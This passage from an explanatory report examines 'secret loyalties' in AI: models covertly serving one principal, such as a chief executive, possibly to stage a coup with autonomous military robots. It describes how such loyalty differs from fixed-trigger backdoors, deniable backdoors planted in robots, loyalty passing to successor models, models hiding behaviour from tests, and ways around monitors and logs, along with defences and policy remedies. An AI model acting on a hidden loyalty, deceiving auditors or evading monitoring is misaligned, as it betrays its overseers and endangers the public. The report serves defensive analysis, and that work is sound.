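| Hacking | Whoever has by far the best hacking AI | They share unintended vulnerabilities | Often, one flaw at a time |
| Secret build-up of a private force | A company leader or an official | Nothing | No, because the dangerous robots belong to someone else |

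A flawed chain of command is mainly a political problem. An army in a hurry might buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority when they conflict. Anyone allowed to read the specification could object, though a popular leader might ignore them.

Hackers don't need the manufacturer's help, but they have to find usable flaws in many kinds of robot and exploit them all before anyone can respond. Forethought thinks this could happen if one company's AI had designed most of the robots in a rush and reused the same software. Hacking and secret loyalty can also overlap. If inspectors examined weapons closely but not the AI that designed them, a secretly loyal AI could leave a deniable backdoor in every robot by making it look like an ordinary bug.

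### A goal instead of a trigger

In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses in advance both the trigger and what the AI does in response. A recognition model trained to overlook a marking, for example, does so every time, even if an enemy has copied the marking. With a secret loyalty, the attacker chooses only whom the AI serves, and the model works out how to help them and when it is safe to act. A robot planner with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly for years, then block the road to parliament when that would help the person it serves in a political crisis.

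*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that a secretly loyal model has to represent who its principal is and what that person wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge the risk of discovery. A small target recogniser can't do any of that, so most of the AI in today's weapons could carry a backdoor with a fixed trigger but not a secret loyalty. The danger would come from future robots that use a general-purpose model as their planner, or from a secretly loyal model that designs simpler robots and hides an ordinary backdoor in them.

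Joe Kwon and colleagues describe a range of cases between these extremes in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). They use two scales, according to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. One measures how wide a range of situations activates the hidden behaviour, and the other measures how freely the model chooses what to do. A model that gives one fixed response to a password is at the bottom of both scales, and a model that constantly looks for ways to help its principal, by any means, is at the top.

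Researchers have built only modest examples of hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger trained language models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate the loyalty. A fixed trigger worked almost every time and took far less training. The loyalty also activated by mistake in about 2% of conversations that were similar but didn't meet the conditions. If robots with that error rate encountered 100 such near misses during exercises, there would be about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) that at least one would activate the loyalty.

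The closest real case to a secret loyalty is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users noticed that it looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and users could see the behaviour, so it was not a secret loyalty. But it shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight without its developer announcing it.

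### Why a chief executive worries researchers more than a lone engineer

A lone engineer might manage to tamper with one copy of a model, but colleagues decide which version the company adopts, and a chief executive can influence that decision. Forethought adds that leaders can demand unmonitored access to models without safety restrictions, perhaps by claiming that it makes them more productive, and can direct more computing power to their own projects.

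Dave Banerjee, who studies how to protect AI models from tampering, largely agrees in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026). He points out that executives and technical leaders will be among the last people AI replaces. He also worries about foreign governments, because he expects several to have agents inside the leading companies by the time AI can do AI research by itself.

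The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people work on this subject and they often work together. Kwon's announcement of the research agenda lists Davidson, Banerjee, Lamerton and Roger among its ten authors. A chief executive also has a lot to lose and can already gain enormous wealth and influence legally, which should make an attempt less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

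### Objections, and what has changed since 2025

In April 2025 the best objection was that too many people would have to miss the tampering. Engineers, safety researchers and security staff all worked on each new model, and any of them could have raised the alarm. In an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee similarly argued that an attacker would probably wait until AI could do all of the research, because until then too many potential whistleblowers would be involved. An attacker who started sooner would have to tamper with each new model separately and risk discovery every time.

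This objection has weakened the most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

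People at these companies still set the broad direction of research and decide which models to release. But Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. They worry mainly about an AI system that develops bad goals by accident, but one that served a hidden principal could use the same openings. Automation also helps defenders, because automated monitors can check far more activity than people can, and a plotter would have to corrupt or evade them too.

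Some new evidence suggests that one model can pass a preference to another. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a model's preference for the United Kingdom spread to models from other families through its answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed every explicit reference to the country. But naming the UK as a favourite country is very different from plotting on its behalf, and no published experiment appears to have passed a full secret loyalty through several generations of AI.

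The claim that tests might miss a secret loyalty has also gained support beyond Lamerton and Roger's failed black-box audits. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In mid-2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged in *AI Integrity* that existing models still lacked the intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker. That may soon change, since models are getting better at recognising tests and hiding their behaviour.

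The military premises have gained much less support. Ukraine's attack with 28 armed ground robots in November showed that an army will send robots where it would once have sent soldiers. But most such robots still have human operators, who would notice if a robot stopped obeying them. Few forces are close to the full autonomy that Forethought has in mind.

Robots also need charged batteries, ammunition and repairs, and human crews still provide nearly all of these. In the earlier example of a fleet of 1,000, an attacker reached 400 robots, but only eight of them were armed. Relying on crews would make it hard for robots to occupy a country, but it may not prevent a coup, which can be over within a day. After that, the new ruler would need the crews' cooperation unless machines had taken over their jobs too.

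Rival units would probably resist, as they did in Turkey in 2016, when police and loyal troops defeated a coup overnight. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist whose work Forethought cites, argues that officers tend to side with whoever they expect to win. If robots suddenly turned on the government, the confusion might keep some units in their barracks. The attack might also unite the army, since no soldier would have friends on the other side. But a plotter could seize key buildings with a small number of robots and switch off the rest.

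Forethought worried that a single company might get so far ahead that nobody else could check its models. That has not happened as of late 2026. Several companies still have models of broadly similar strength, which makes it easier to find an auditor with good enough AI.

### Banerjee's case for the defenders

Banerjee thinks secret loyalties will become a serious risk within a few years but will be easier to defend against than misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals that nobody intended. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to make the AI loyal in the intended way, keep the loyalty hidden, and have an AI that was capable enough and in the right place to act. He expects AI that can do AI research to arrive before AI with serious control over robots. If he is right, the decisive tampering could happen at an AI company years before an army buys the robots.

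He gives five reasons to think defenders have the advantage. One is that people have to install a secret loyalty, so defenders can copy their method on a test model and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because the method may leave no usable trace.

He also expects attackers to have AI systems do the technical work, and a person has to give those systems instructions. Monitoring those instructions should be easier than understanding everything a very capable AI does. Monitoring works well against an engineer, but it works against a chief executive only if the executive can't switch it off or edit the logs.

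Models from different companies also probably won't be secretly loyal to the same principal, so a government could have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check each other's work. Misaligned AI, by contrast, might fail in the same way at every company, because they all face the same unsolved problem. Checks between companies require rivals of similar ability, however, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead eventually.

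Catching an attacker once may be enough to stop them, because the company can fire them and the state can prosecute them. A foreign intelligence service is harder to get rid of, and a chief executive would be hard to punish if the government depended on their company.

Banerjee's last reason is that there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of hostile states, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes every insider with the right access. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them.

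Lamerton and Roger's results support this idea more than their pessimistic conclusion suggests. When auditors knew the principal, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. At 10%, 30 independent questions would have about a 96% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9³⁰), so testing 25 suspects would take only 750 questions. However, the same questions worked in at most 3% of attempts on models trained mostly on ordinary conversations. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they decided which answers counted.

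Defenders have another advantage if the plot depends on passing the loyalty from one model to the next. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but can pass its loyalty to successors only through the company's training data, training systems or stored models. Those are far easier to guard than everything the model says and does, provided the monitors are trustworthy.

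Nobody knows how well most of these defences would work. Kwon and colleagues published a research agenda in May 2026 aimed at finding out. They want researchers to build more test models with secret loyalties, try existing defences on them, and establish which attacks are practical. They also call for work on protecting the monitors and on finding and removing loyalties in finished models. Studying which attacks work could also help attackers, so researchers will have to be careful about what they publish.

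### How far the remedies would help

Forethought's main remedies address different routes to a coup. The table gives a rough assessment of each.

| Remedy | Against a secret loyalty | Against an openly flawed chain of command | Against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers | Helps, unless they all rely on the same AI | Little effect if one person commands all the robots | Helps if their software really differs |
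| Audits with full access | Helps, if auditors also examine the supplier's internal AI | Exposes the problem, but someone has to act on it | Finds some of the flaws |
| Security that binds senior executives | Helps most | Little effect | Little effect |
| Limits on how many robots one person may command | Little effect by itself | Helps most | Little effect by itself |

Buying from several suppliers limits how many robots any one chief executive could control. But with four equal suppliers, four chief executives might each be able to take over a quarter of the fleet, which might be enough for a coup. A military can also use independent suppliers' models to check each other, and the Pentagon lost one such check when it shut out Anthropic in 2026.

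If the tampering happened inside the AI company years earlier, auditors would need to examine the finished robot and also the models the company uses internally, along with their training data and usage records. Pistillo and colleagues propose a US government standard for reporting how much review and decision-making AI companies have handed over to AI. Such reports would not reveal a secret loyalty, but they would show the government when hardly anyone was left to notice one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tests in which government teams try to break into AI companies' systems and private firms try to poison the companies' models. They also want voluntary security standards, but an executive planning a coup would not adopt them.

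Security that binds executives prevents anyone, however senior, from changing a model's training alone, using an unrestricted model without monitoring, or editing the logs. Much of the technology already exists, and Banerjee says the main obstacle is getting companies to install it and accept slower work. Another difficulty is that legitimate research, such as Lamerton and Roger's, can look exactly like an attack. Forethought suggests logging such work, checking it against each person's official duties, and requiring more approvals for projects that use a lot of computing power.

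An executive could still dismiss the security staff. People outside the company therefore need their own copies of the logs, and these people shouldn't all answer to the head of state, who might also want to stage a coup. Forethought recommends sharing access and records with the company's board, outside auditors and legislators from more than one party.

A limit on how many robots one person may command would partly restore the old need for soldiers' consent. If nobody could command more than 50 armed robots, a plotter who needed 1,000 would have to recruit 19 other officers. But a secretly loyal robot might ignore the limit, because its software determines whose orders it follows. An army would therefore have to enforce the limit with a separately built interlock and give the keys to different officers.

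Forethought also wants AI companies to train models to refuse to help with coups and to put this rule in their government contracts. This has become legally risky in the United States since the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's supply-chain-risk label, because a model's refusal of a task might be treated as manipulation, even if the task was an illegal order to surround Congress. Congress could remove this risk by stating in law that refusing an illegal order is not manipulation.

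Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader might remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. It argues that powerful people should agree to the protections now, while none of them knows who would benefit from a coup. If the AI companies' forecasts are right, the protections inside those companies need to be working by 2027 or 2028, probably well before any army has enough autonomous robots to carry out a coup.
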